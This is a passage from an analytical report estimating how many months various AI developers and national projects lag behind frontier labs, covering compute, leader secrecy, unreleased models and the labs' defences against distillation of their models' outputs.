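| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 3.0 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 6.7 |
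| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 7.4 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro (August) | 8.5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 11.2 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 12.7 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | 14.8 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 18.7 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 19.2 |

Even the leaders were behind the line, because nobody had set a record since June. Of the other eleven developers, the closest was 6.7 months behind. The median lag was 8.5 months and the average was 11. Some figures are too high because Epoch hasn't scored some models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Mistral Large 3.

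The list also leaves out developers that gave up. The Chinese start-ups Baichuan and 01.AI released competitive open models in 2023, but their last entries in Epoch's data date from September 2023 and March 2024. An estimate of a new project's chances should include such developers too.

### Four companies

The next table shows the lag on the day of each release. The frontier line jumps from about 132.6 to 137.3 points on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so any score between those values counts as reached that day. The compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

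| Model | Released | ECI | Training compute (FLOP) | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | | | | |
| Grok-2 | Dec 2024 | 130.8 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 |
| Grok 3 | Apr 2025 | 139.1 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 5.4 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 146.9 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | Jul 2026 | 153.9 | – | 7.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | 156.2 | – | 7.0 |
| **Meta** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | 129.0 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 |
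| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 133.0 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.8 |
| Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | 152.6 | – | 5.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Aug 2026 | 155.2 | – | 7.6 |
| **Mistral** | | | | |
| Mistral Large 2 | Jul 2024 | 127.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 7.9 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.3 | – | 7.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Apr 2026 | 142.5 | – | 15.1 |
| **DeepSeek** | | | | |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | – | 10.8 |
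| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 133.1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 149.2 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.3 |
| V4 Pro update | Aug 2026 | 155.2 | – | 7.9 |

The figures for 2024 are very rough, because the frontier was rising so slowly that a small error in the score meant a large error in months. The 90% interval for Llama 3.1's score corresponds to a lag of two to 13 months. The later figures are more reliable, but differences of a month or two still mean little.

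**xAI** is the clearest case of a company that reached the frontier by spending heavily. Elon Musk announced it in July 2023, four months after GPT-4 came out. A year later it began training on Colossus, a Memphis cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips that it had built in about four months. It soon doubled the cluster's size, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the hardware for the enlarged cluster cost about $7 billion. Grok 3 used more than ten times as much compute as Grok-2, and Grok 4 came within two months of the frontier line, two years after the company's launch.

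DeepSeek-V3.2 came out less than five months after Grok 4 and scored almost the same, with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated compute. That estimate is speculative, but if it is roughly right, xAI's extra compute gave it a lead over DeepSeek of about five months. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve founders had left, and the models it released that summer were seven or eight months behind the frontier.

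Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) is more favourable, reporting that Grok 4.6 scored about level with GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index. On the ECI, Grok was five points behind. Kimi K3's results differ between the two indexes in much the same way, so Grok may well have caught up in coding and agent tasks.

**Meta** fell back despite having far more money than most followers. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with nearly twice as much compute as GPT-4. Its successor, Llama 4 Maverick, was trained with about a seventeenth as much as Llama 3.1, because Meta had switched to a design that activates only some of the parameters for each token. Maverick scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, which was three months older, and well below R1. Its reception got worse when users found that Meta had entered a specially tuned version, not the public one, in a popular chatbot ranking. Meta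 never released Behemoth, the much larger Llama 4 model it had announced at the same time.

Meta fell behind mostly because it released nothing stronger than Llama 4 for a year. Llama 4 Maverick was 6.8 months behind the frontier at release, less than two months worse than Llama 3.1. By 7 April 2026, Meta's lag had grown to almost 19 months. During that year, Meta invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, whose chief executive, Alexandr Wang, came to lead a new AI group at Meta. Ten months after the investment, the group's first model, Muse Spark, cut the lag to about six months.

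That is the largest recovery in the table, although its exact size is uncertain. Muse Spark scored 154.6 in an earlier edition of Epoch AI's data and 152.6 in the September edition, a difference of nearly two months. Meta also had advantages few followers could match, including about $72 billion in capital spending in 2025. Even so, a Meta employee told Axios in August that the company still felt behind the leading laboratories.

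**Mistral**, founded in Paris in April 2023, stayed roughly the same distance behind the frontier for its first two years. Mistral Large 2 used about as much compute as GPT-4 and arrived 16 months after it, with a slightly higher score. Medium 3 was also about eight months behind, but the lag then nearly doubled. Mistral has raised large sums by European standards, but the €1.7 billion (about $2 billion) it raised in September 2025 is about a seventh of what Meta invested in Scale AI alone. Mistral also sells smaller models that customers can run on their own computers, so part of the lag reflects a choice of market. Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, has no score, so it is hard to tell when the lag began to grow.

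**DeepSeek** cut its lag behind the frontier from 11 months to two in the eight months between V2 and R1, but the lag was back up to nine months with V4-Pro. The compute used in its final training runs grew from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP between V3 and V4-Pro, or about 2.3-fold a year. If the frontier's compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, DeepSeek's slower growth should add about 3.5 months to its lag each year. The measured lag grew by about 4.4 months a year. The figures are rough, so the close match may be partly luck, but it suggests that a shortage of compute is enough to explain DeepSeek's slide. The August update then gained six points in under four months, somewhat more than the frontier usually gains in that time.

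### What separated holding the lag from losing it

In early 2025, which projects kept up depended largely on how quickly they adopted reinforcement learning for reasoning. DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months after o1-preview, and xAI added reasoning to Grok 3 in February. Llama 4 came out in April without a reasoning model, more than two months after DeepSeek had published its method. Mistral released its first reasoning model, Magistral, in June. Meta had the chips and access to DeepSeek's paper, so its weakness was in turning a published method into a product quickly.

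Frequent releases mattered even more. A lab's lag grows by a month for every month it goes without a better model, so one failed generation put Meta a year further behind. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, K2.5, K2.6 and K3 between November 2025 and July 2026, and each was the best Chinese model at release. Releasing smaller improvements more often also limits the damage when one disappoints.

Compute seems to have been necessary but not sufficient. xAI reached the frontier with huge clusters, then fell behind while it still had them. DeepSeek and Moonshot did better than their compute would predict, but DeepSeek fell further behind while its training runs grew slowly. No developer in the table stayed less than three months behind the frontier for long with little compute.

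Leading projects can also fall behind. Google set the ECI record with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but by September 2026 its best model with an ECI score was about level with Kimi K3. Axios reports that many senior researchers have left Google, including its chief scientist, and that the company has had setbacks with its flagship model.

These explanations are based on only a handful of companies and were made after the fact. Staff losses, for example, could be a cause of falling behind or a result of it. The effect of a missed release is the most certain of these findings because it follows from the definition of the lag.

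### Public and national projects

Governments have paid for language models in several ways, from research grants to contests between companies. The table compares five projects. Most of the compute figures use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, counting only parameters active for each token.

| Project | Public support | Training compute (FLOP) | Start to release | Distance at release |
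|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (international, 2022) | About €3 million of computing time | 3.7 × 10²³ | 14 months | Slightly more compute than GPT-3, 25 months later |
| Falcon-180B (Abu Dhabi, 2023) | Not published | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Not published | 14 ECI points below GPT-4, then six months old |
| Teuken-7B (Germany, 2024) | About €14 million | 1.7 × 10²³ | 35 months | Under a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4, then 20 months old |
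| Apertus 70B (Switzerland, 2025) | Computing time worth about $12 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 21 months | Below the first GPT-4 in mathematics, 30 months later |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea, 2025) | A share of about $390 million | 1.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 months | Roughly nine months |

Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre built **Apertus**. They launched their joint initiative in December 2023 and released the model in September 2025. Training took about 6 million chip-hours on the public supercomputer Alps, or $12 million worth of computing at $2 per chip-hour. The run used slightly more compute than Epoch AI estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a far stronger model released less than five months later. The size of the final run therefore can't explain the gap in capability, although the Swiss team probably had much less left over for experiments than Moonshot.

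Apertus also followed strict data rules. The team removed pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, including pages collected before the request. The effect on general ability seems to have been small. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) compared small models trained with and without such pages and found almost no difference in general knowledge, though knowledge of specialist fields such as medicine suffered when major publishers were missing.

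The project's slow pace probably did more harm. The Swiss team planned it before reasoning models existed and released Apertus, without reasoning training, a year after o1-preview. Apertus scored 36.2% on MATH, below the 42.5% that Microsoft researchers had measured for GPT-4 in March 2023. The test conditions differed, and reasoning training helps most in mathematics, so the gap in general capability may have been smaller. The team also wanted a fully documented model that covered over a thousand languages, which is useful work that a frontier comparison doesn't measure.

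**European consortia** have had less money and longer schedules. The German government began funding OpenGPT-X in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Almost three years later, the consortium released Teuken-7B, a small model for the official languages of the European Union. OpenEuroLLM began in February 2025 with 20 partner organisations, a three-year plan and a budget of €37.4 million, plus separate computing time on public supercomputers. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier moves 42 points in three years, more than the distance between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. If a consortium fixes its design in the grant application, the leaders will have passed its target long before the final report.

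BLOOM shows that a consortium can move faster. More than a thousand volunteer researchers from many countries planned, trained and released it in about 14 months, using a French public supercomputer. They had a single large run to organise and a deadline for their computing time. BLOOM matched GPT-3's training compute two years after GPT-3, and within another year GPT-4 had used more than fifty times as much.

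**Falcon** had better funding. The Technology Innovation Institute, owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B on up to 4,096 chips for about 7 million chip-hours. This took more than four times the compute of Meta's Llama 2 70B, released seven weeks earlier, yet Falcon scored no higher on the ECI (111.7 against 113.6, well within the margin of error). The institute's training recipe was less efficient than Meta's. Its next model in Epoch's data, eight months later, had only 11 billion parameters, and by then the institute was no longer trying to match the frontier.

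**South Korea** has come closest to an official fast-follower policy. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage, for a programme worth about 530 billion won. Their target was to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models released in the previous six months. The ministry planned to drop teams at regular evaluations and end with two.

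The teams presented their first models in late December, less than five months later. They could do this because they already had staff, data and earlier models. LG's technical report describes K-EXAONE as comparable to open-weight models of similar size, including Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking from July 2025. If K-EXAONE equaled that model, it was about nine months behind the frontier line. LG trained it with about a quarter of the compute used for Apertus.

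The programme also required teams to build their models from scratch, and a dispute soon broke out over what that meant. The head of another start-up accused Upstage of basing its model on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air, because some of the two models' parameters looked alike. Upstage showed its training records in public, and the accuser apologised. Critics then found that Naver's model used an image encoder (the part that turns pictures into numbers the language model can process) with weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Naver said it had chosen the encoder for compatibility and pointed out that the core of the model was its own. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver for failing the originality requirement and NC AI for low scores.

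The rule makes the target harder to meet. A team that has to stay within six months of the frontier needs to reuse whatever it can, and borrowing an image encoder saves work that would add little to a country's independence. The ministry made the rule because a national model that depends on another country's weights might become unusable if the licence changed. It could have addressed that risk with less disruption by allowing borrowed parts that a team could later replace. Instead, the programme lost one of the country's most experienced developers in its first round.

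Money was the main constraint for Teuken and BLOOM, while South Korea lost a strong team because of its programme's rules. The research consortia all struggled to keep pace because each trained one large model and then had no successor ready. Falcon struggled because of its training recipe. The Korean programme moved fastest because it paid organisations that already built models, which countries without such companies can't do.

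### Older evidence on imitation

In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) measured the cost of copying 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. These figures cover everything from research to building a factory and starting sales. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, sometimes because the innovator had know-how that nobody else had.

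This supports the idea that copying takes substantial work even when the product is on sale. The percentages don't transfer to AI. Copying might be much cheaper because a follower can download weights or query a closed model, and machinery has no equivalent to either. But Mansfield's imitators had a fixed target, while an AI follower that takes 70% as long as the leader to build each model still finds a newer one on the market when it finishes.

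Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. Imperial Germany caught up with Britain's Dreadnought battleship within a few years. China struggled to match American stealth fighters, despite espionage, foreign suppliers and a globalised economy. Its J-20 entered service about a dozen years after the F-22 and at first lacked a comparable engine. Gilli and Gilli explain that blueprints aren't enough to copy such systems because much of the necessary knowledge comes from the experience of large organisations.

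The argument fits the parts of AI that resemble heavy engineering, such as making advanced chips and running enormous clusters, but it fits the models themselves poorly. Someone who steals the drawings of an engine still has to build it, whereas a copy of a model's weights works exactly like the original. Chinese laboratories have also stayed within months of the frontier for almost two years, which would be surprising if language models were as hard to imitate as fighter aircraft.

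Soviet computing is the closest parallel to a national decision to follow. In late 1967 the Soviet government chose to base its next computers on IBM's System/360, which had reached customers in 1965, instead of continuing with its own incompatible designs. Soviet and East European institutes built compatible machines, known as Ryad, to run IBM's software. Production began around 1972 (Davis and Goodman, 1978, *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*). By then IBM was selling System/370, and the Ryad models based on that appeared in the late 1970s, so the lag was about seven years in both generations.

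The Soviet planners got a large library of working software and stayed roughly as far behind as before, which is what a follower's strategy is meant to achieve. They gave up some independent design work that might have helped them close the gap. But most of their delay came from manufacturing, since they had to make their own components and disk drives. A laboratory that can buy or rent modern chips doesn't face that problem. The comparison is more worrying for a laboratory that has to rely on weaker domestic chips.

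## How would secrecy at the leading labs widen the gap?

The Soviet planners could copy IBM's System/360 because IBM was selling it. A leading AI lab can make copying harder by releasing a model without publishing the methods behind it, or by not releasing it at all.

When a lab hides only its methods, followers can see what is possible but have to work out how to do it. Their knowledge lag grows, and they use chips and researchers' time on experiments they could have skipped if the methods had been published. When a lab hides the model too, followers can't distil it and may not know that the new capability exists. Outsiders can't measure the model, so published estimates of a follower's lag stay the same while the leader moves further ahead.

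### What the leaders no longer publish

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, training compute and data mixture. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, from March 2023, left out all three, along with the hardware and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. By February 2024, the top AI companies were asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*.

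The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting of papers. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* says Google now waits six months before publishing papers it considers strategic. One researcher told the Financial Times that they couldn't imagine Google publishing its Transformer paper today.

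Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that Google also held back research that showed its own models doing badly and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Followers lose little from this, and the six-month embargo matters more to them. All three claims depend on one newspaper's anonymous sources.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed many criteria and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. Among companies in both editions, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, though the new criteria could explain some of those falls too. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs, for example,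 gave its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

The index is a poor measure of what a follower can learn, because it also covers topics such as energy use and usage policies. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average 30 points, while Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI average about 40, but a developer can learn much more from DeepSeek's papers than from what OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-5. The results on individual topics are more useful. Wan and colleagues found that training data and training compute were among the topics companies were most secretive about.

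Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that 80 of 95 notable models from 2025 came without their training code, and only four had open-source code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of their largest models.

No count of the frontier companies' research papers for 2026 seems to exist, and one would reveal little about secrecy, because a company can publish often and still withhold its best training methods. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure et al., 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and studied the 1,178 on safety and reliability. In this area, the leading companies increasingly concentrated on alignment (making models behave as intended) and testing. Alignment overlaps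 with post-training, so followers can learn something from these papers, but few are likely to explain how to build a more capable model.

### Ideas still get out

DeepSeek matched o1 in 130 days without a published method to follow, and SemiAnalysis sees the same pattern in each period of AI development. Staff also spread ideas, both by changing jobs and by talking about their work. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) mentioned insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting about new capabilities.

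Followers also have more of each other's work to read, so the supply of published research doesn't depend only on a few American companies. Chinese institutions produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI. China also leads in total AI publications and citations. These figures cover all of AI, not just language models, and end before R1's release.

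This evidence makes secrecy look less effective than it is, because it leaves out methods that have stayed secret. Outsiders usually hear about a secret method only after someone has leaked or rediscovered it.

Anthropic may have such a method. It credits human research with the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview but withholds the details as "research-sensitive", according to passages reproduced in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. Followers learned in April 2026 that a large jump was possible, but not how to make it. By 1 September, no Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had reached 161, the score scaling01 estimates for Mythos Preview. This doesn't prove that any such method stayed secret, because less than five months had passed and Chinese laboratories usually take longer to match a frontier model.

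### What a longer knowledge lag costs

In the fixed-lag formula, where g and a are the yearly growth factors for the leaders' compute and algorithmic efficiency, each extra month of knowledge lag adds this many months to the total lag:

ln a / ln(ga)

With g = 5, the result is about 0.4 if a = 3 and about 0.6 if a = 10. It is less than one because the leaders improve through both compute and methods, and secrecy delays only the methods. The follower could avoid the extra lag by using more compute. The table gives the extra lag and the additional compute needed to avoid it.

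| Extra knowledge lag | Added to the total lag, a = 3 | Added to the total lag, a = 10 | Compute needed to avoid it, a = 3 | Compute needed to avoid it, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.4 months | 0.6 months | 1.1 times as much | 1.2 times as much |
| 3 months | 1.2 months | 1.8 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 2.4 months | 3.5 months | 1.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 4.9 months | 7.1 months | 3 times | 10 times |

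An embargo like Google's would therefore widen the gap by about 2.5 to 3.5 months if followers had no other source of new methods. They have several other sources, so the real effect is probably much smaller. If followers took 130 days to work out every new method, as DeepSeek did with o1, they would be 1.7 to 2.5 months further behind than if the leaders published everything immediately.

Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* also uses months to measure how much more insiders at AI companies know than outsiders, and notes that two months of information could be worth far more if research speeds up. In the formula, faster progress in methods raises *a*, so each month of secrecy adds more to the lag.

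These calculations assume that followers learn every method after a fixed delay. If secrecy also slows followers' progress, the lag keeps growing. Suppose the leaders' efficiency triples each year while followers, with less published research to learn from, only double theirs. With g = 5, the lag grows by about 1.8 months every year.

The formula also leaves out the compute needed for extra experiments. In the earlier illustration, the follower used three of its ten units of compute for final training runs. With a = 3, if secrecy forced it to move one of those three units to experiments, it would fall about 1.8 months further behind.

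The formula's most serious omission is a secret discovery on the scale of reasoning models. It assumes that methods improve smoothly, but early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some tests, by an estimate Epoch AI cites. If a leader made another tenfold discovery that nobody else had, every follower would fall a further ln 10 / ln(ga) years behind. That is ten months if a = 3 and seven if a = 10, and the extra gap would last as long as the secret did.

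OpenAI's secret about reasoning models was probably short-lived partly because the release of o1 showed rivals what was possible. If OpenAI had kept o1 for its own staff, DeepSeek might have taken much longer to respond. The 130 days it took are therefore weak evidence of how quickly followers would discover a method they didn't know existed.

### Models that outsiders can't use

Companies normally have a model for some time before they release it, because they have to test it. The table shows three cases where the dates are public.

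| Model | Earliest known date | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI had it in-house six months before release | March 2023, to the public | 6 |
| o3 | OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025, to the public | 3.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's staff had it on 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 1.4 |

The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), which adds that companies appear to have used Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 internally before release. The o3 dates come from Epoch AI's data, although OpenAI may have improved the model between those dates. scaling01 points out that the February version of Mythos Preview may not have been the one Anthropic described in April.

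The public got an Anthropic model as strong as Mythos Preview three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) calls Mythos Preview the company's most capable model to date, but Anthropic gave access only to partners who would use it for defensive cyber security. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and in July its ECI score was about 160, close to the estimate for Mythos Preview.

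Anthropic offers the same model in two versions. Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cyber security, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

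These restrictions hide little of the general frontier, because ordinary users get the same underlying model, but they matter a lot for cyber security. A comparison that used only the public versions would understate what the leaders' models can do, and might wrongly suggest that followers had caught up.

OpenAI's mathematics results suggest that it has a stronger model that nobody outside the company can use. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include formal proofs that a program can check, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The manuscripts are good evidence of unreleased ability in mathematics, but they don't show that the model is better at everything else.

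Some second-hand reports hint at a broader lead. FutureSearch's *OpenAI step change model release date*, a forecast that collects such reports, says that an unreleased OpenAI model scored 0.875 on a test called BenchCAD 2.0, compared with 0.594 for Astra. It also says that another development model scored 63.7% on a set of tasks called Ironclad, compared with 55.0% for Astra. Outsiders can't check either result.

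A model used in-house can also be public, as when a company lets a released model carry out AI research with unusual freedom. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) treats such use as a safety concern whether or not the public can use the model, and prefers the separate term "unreleased models" for those that outsiders can't get. Only unreleased models or functions put the public frontier behind the true one.

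### How much do public comparisons miss?

Epoch AI lists the leaders' release decisions as a limitation of its estimate for open-weight models. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the public learns about a model's capabilities around the time of its release, and it is unclear whether companies assess in-house models the same way. Any estimate of the hidden lead therefore has to rely on the few known dates.

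Suppose a follower's model comes out L months after the leader released an equally good one. If the leader had its model in-house for u months before release and the follower had its own for v months, then the follower reached that capability

L + u − v

months after the leader. The follower's own wait shortens the lag because it too has models that outsiders haven't seen.

Kimi K2.5 matched o3 on the ECI. It came out 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after OpenAI announced o3. If the announced version was as good as the released one, and Moonshot released K2.5 as soon as it was ready, the true lag was almost four months longer than the gap between the release dates.

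The forecast lag changes in the same way. scaling01 forecasts how many months after 7 April Chinese models will match Mythos Preview. Counting from 24 February instead raises the forecast from 8.6 to 9.9 months for Moonshot and from 11 to 12.4 months for Chinese models as a whole.

Followers rarely disclose how long they test their models, so v is mostly unknown. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing at American laboratories could account for about a month of difference, and deliberate restrictions add to that. A reasonable guess for u − v is one to three months, which would turn a public lag of six to eight months into a true lag of roughly seven to eleven. The guess could easily be too high, because the known delays may come from unusually cautious releases. It could also be too low if OpenAI's mathematics model is a general model that the company has had for months.

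Followers can also appear to catch up when the leading labs wait longer to release their models. If the labs start holding each model for three months longer, the public frontier stops moving for three months and followers appear to gain that much, even though the labs' internal progress hasn't slowed. In July 2026, scaling01 suspected that this was the main reason Kimi K3 appeared to catch up. The release of GPT-6 Astra seven weeks later almost doubled K3's distance from the best public model, which is consistent with the suspicion but doesn't show that Astra was ready in July.

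The relevant lag depends on the follower's aim. A company competing for customers can measure its lag against released models, since customers can't buy unreleased ones. A government assessing what a rival state's companies can do should add the months by which those companies' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones.

### What limits secrecy

Companies have a strong reason to release models because they need revenue to pay for training. But in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models that can do AI research in-house, and only 20% expected a public release. One participant expected companies to keep their large base models and sell cheaper models distilled from them, partly because releasing the originals would let rivals distil them. Followers would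 then still learn roughly what is possible, but the models available for them to distil would be weaker.

Companies face less commercial pressure to publish their methods, because customers can judge a model by using it and have little need to know how the company trained it.

Safety rules can make companies disclose more, but mostly about risk. California's SB 53, for example, covers the danger that people lose control of a frontier system. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that current rules draw an unclear line between exempt research and regulated deployment, so a company could avoid the obligations by classifying a model as research even if its staff use it every day. Better rules could reveal that a hidden model exists without telling followers how to build it. The transparency scores support this. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice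 for general-purpose AI score slightly higher, but Wan and colleagues attribute most of the difference to information such as usage policies.

Regulation can also increase secrecy. scaling01 believes OpenAI and Anthropic held back their most capable models in July because the law was unclear about models with dangerous cyber, biological or chemical abilities.

The need to recruit gives labs a reason to publish, because many researchers want credit for their work. According to Semafor, technology companies attracted academics for a decade partly by promising that they could keep publishing. The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity AI, was urging researchers to stay out of the big technology companies and publish openly. So far this pressure hasn't reversed the decline in publication, perhaps because the leaders can pay much more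 than universities and most followers.

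## Can leading labs and governments stop distillation?

A company can keep its training methods secret, but it has to show customers what its model writes, and a rival can pose as a customer. The leading labs have tried to keep rivals out and to make their models' answers less useful to them. The US government began to back these efforts in April 2026.

Anthropic's accusations have grown much larger since February. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the company's figures for that summer, which outsiders can't check.

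| Developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges, twelve times the February figure. If each exchange contains 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumes, the total is roughly 2 to 5 trillion tokens.

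### What the defences cost

Most defences protect the model's reasoning, because a student model usually learns more from it than from the answer alone. American developers often hide the reasoning or show only a summary. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) points out that this also deprives users of text that helps them see how the model reached an answer and whether to trust it.

Claude returns its reasoning in encrypted form, so a customer's software can send it back with the next message but not read it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a newer restriction on editing earlier parts of the conversation. It applies to all accounts on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts opened since 31 August 2026 on several other models. Honest developers also made such edits, for example to shorten a long conversation. They now have to change their software or let Claude continue without its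 earlier reasoning, which can use many more tokens.

Identity checks and regional limits cost labs sales. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and Mediafax's *SUA* reports that in September 2025 the company also barred majority Chinese-controlled companies wherever they operate. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security researchers and start-ups, so honest applicants in those groups also face stricter checks.

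Detection systems look for large numbers of similar requests aimed at one skill. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that distillers were getting 10 to 100 times less of Claude's reasoning than before, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. It had banned tens of thousands of accounts and reported a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that nobody has audited these results and that they cover only Anthropic's own service.

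Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% can affect many customers. If one request in a thousand comes from a distiller and the filter catches 90% of those, slightly more than half of the blocked requests would be legitimate. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so some legitimate customers probably pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

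Anthropic also gives up revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). At that price, a trillion tokens would bring in $50 million, but the actual figure is probably much lower because most of the reported campaigns used cheaper models.

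If one company defends against distillation, distillers may move to another. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reports that by April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information about suspected distillation. Competitors that coordinate risk breaking antitrust law, so Sokhansanj recommends a narrow legal exemption for such sharing.

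### Changing the text itself

A company that wants to keep showing its model's reasoning could alter the text so that it teaches a student less. Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed doing this as the model chooses each token. Normally a model picks token a with probability p_T(a). Leaving out the temperature setting, their method makes the choice proportional to

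p_T(a) × e^(λh(a)),

where h(a) estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, and λ sets the strength of the effect. The defender doesn't know which student a rival will train, so it estimates h with a small stand-in model.

Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 50% and 45%, and λh is 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The second token's weight rises to about 55%, so it becomes more likely to be chosen than the first. A token that the teacher considers very unlikely stays unlikely, so the text should still lead to the right answer.

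Savani and colleagues found that students learned much less from the altered text while the teacher kept most of its accuracy. A higher λ harms the student more but also degrades the teacher more. Accuracy doesn't capture all of the method's drawbacks. In later tests, *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the model sometimes switched languages mid-reasoning, and notes that running the stand-in model takes extra compute. *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes nonsense words and repeated loops.

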